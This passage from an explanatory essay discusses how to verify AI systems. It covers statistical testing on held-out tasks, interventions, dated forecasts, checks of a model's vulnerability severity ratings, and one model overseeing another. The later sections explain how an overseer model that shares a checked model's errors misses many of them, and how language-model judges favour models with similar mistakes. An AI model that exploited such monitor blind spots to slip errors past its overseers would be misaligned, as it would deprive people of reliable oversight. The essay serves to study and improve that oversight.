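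They also have to choose the right property to preserve. Someone who mistypes (+ 2 3 4) as (2 3 4) used to get an error message. Although the accepted rule is a conservative extension, under it they get 24 instead of the intended 9.

### Tests against the world

A proof about a model of a machine cannot show that the model matches the machine. Somebody has to check that by running the machine and comparing its behavior with the model.

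Suppose an AI system completes 300 test tasks without a failure, and none of the tasks was in its training data. If it failed on 1% of such tasks, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So its failure rate is probably below 1%, but this estimate applies only to tasks of the kind tested. The taxi model trained on shortest routes did very well on new trips and badly once there were detours. Testers can guard against this by holding back whole environments as well as individual tasks. For example, they could test a coding system on a programming language or a company's software that its developers never used during training.

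Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the same observations. If a model attributes a crash to one line of code, an engineer can repair only that line and run the program again. If the program still crashes, the model's explanation was wrong or incomplete, even if it was consistent with the rest of the code.

Dated predictions prevent a system from adjusting its account afterwards. If it records 20 forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and only 14 come true, it was probably overconfident. If the events were independent and each really had a 90% chance, 14 or fewer would come true about 1% of the time.

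The search for software bugs is a large practical example. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that 6,202 were high or critical severity. Anthropic or independent security firms then checked some of them. Running a program can confirm that an input crashes it, but the severity of a flaw also depends on how people deploy the software, which is hard to tell from the code. Of 27 findings discussed in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 14 had the wrong severity rating, and 13 of those were too high.

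Anthropic had reported 89% agreement between the model's severity ratings and those of security contractors. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier calls this impressive but incomplete, because outsiders did not know how many false alarms the model's unfiltered output contained. The error rate for all findings could be estimated from a random sample of them, but not from a selected set.

### One model checking another

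People cannot read everything that AI systems produce, so developers often use one model to check another. This helps less when the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly, they would agree only a third of the time on questions with four options.

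Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and also between more accurate models. The measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so the higher agreement between accurate models does not come from both being right. It may arise partly because some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and better models could be more likely to choose them. An overseer that shared these errors would still miss them.

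An overseer can miss many more errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong, and an equally accurate overseer flags every answer that differs from its own. If the overseer's mistakes are independent of the model's and spread evenly across the three wrong options, it repeats about 3% of the model's errors and catches the rest. If instead the overseer is wrong on half the questions the model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the errors, nine times as many.

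Shared mistakes can also bias a judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as capabilities increased. Using a judge from a different developer therefore helps, but less than one might expect, because the two models may still make similar mistakes.

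There is still a good case for this kind of oversight. Even the second overseer in the calculation catches 70% of the errors, and it can check every answer, while people can check only a few. It can also use evidence that the first model did not have, for example by running the code under review.

A weaker model can help to train a stronger one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the hypothesis of weak-to-strong generalisation, that a strong model trained on a weak model's imperfect labels will outperform the weak model. This can happen if the weak model's mistakes are irregular, because the strong model learns the pattern in the correct labels more easily than the mistakes. Goel and co-authors found that the gains depended heavily on differences between the two models' knowledge. According to *The Oversight Game*, a 2024 study found that weak models could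 judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability became too large.

People can find out whether an overseer shares a model's errors by checking a random sample of the answers the overseer approved. For the overseer that misses 30% of errors, about 3.4% of approved answers would be wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain at least one error about 97% of the time. A team that cannot review a million answers may be able to check 100 thoroughly, using experiments or formal proofs where necessary.
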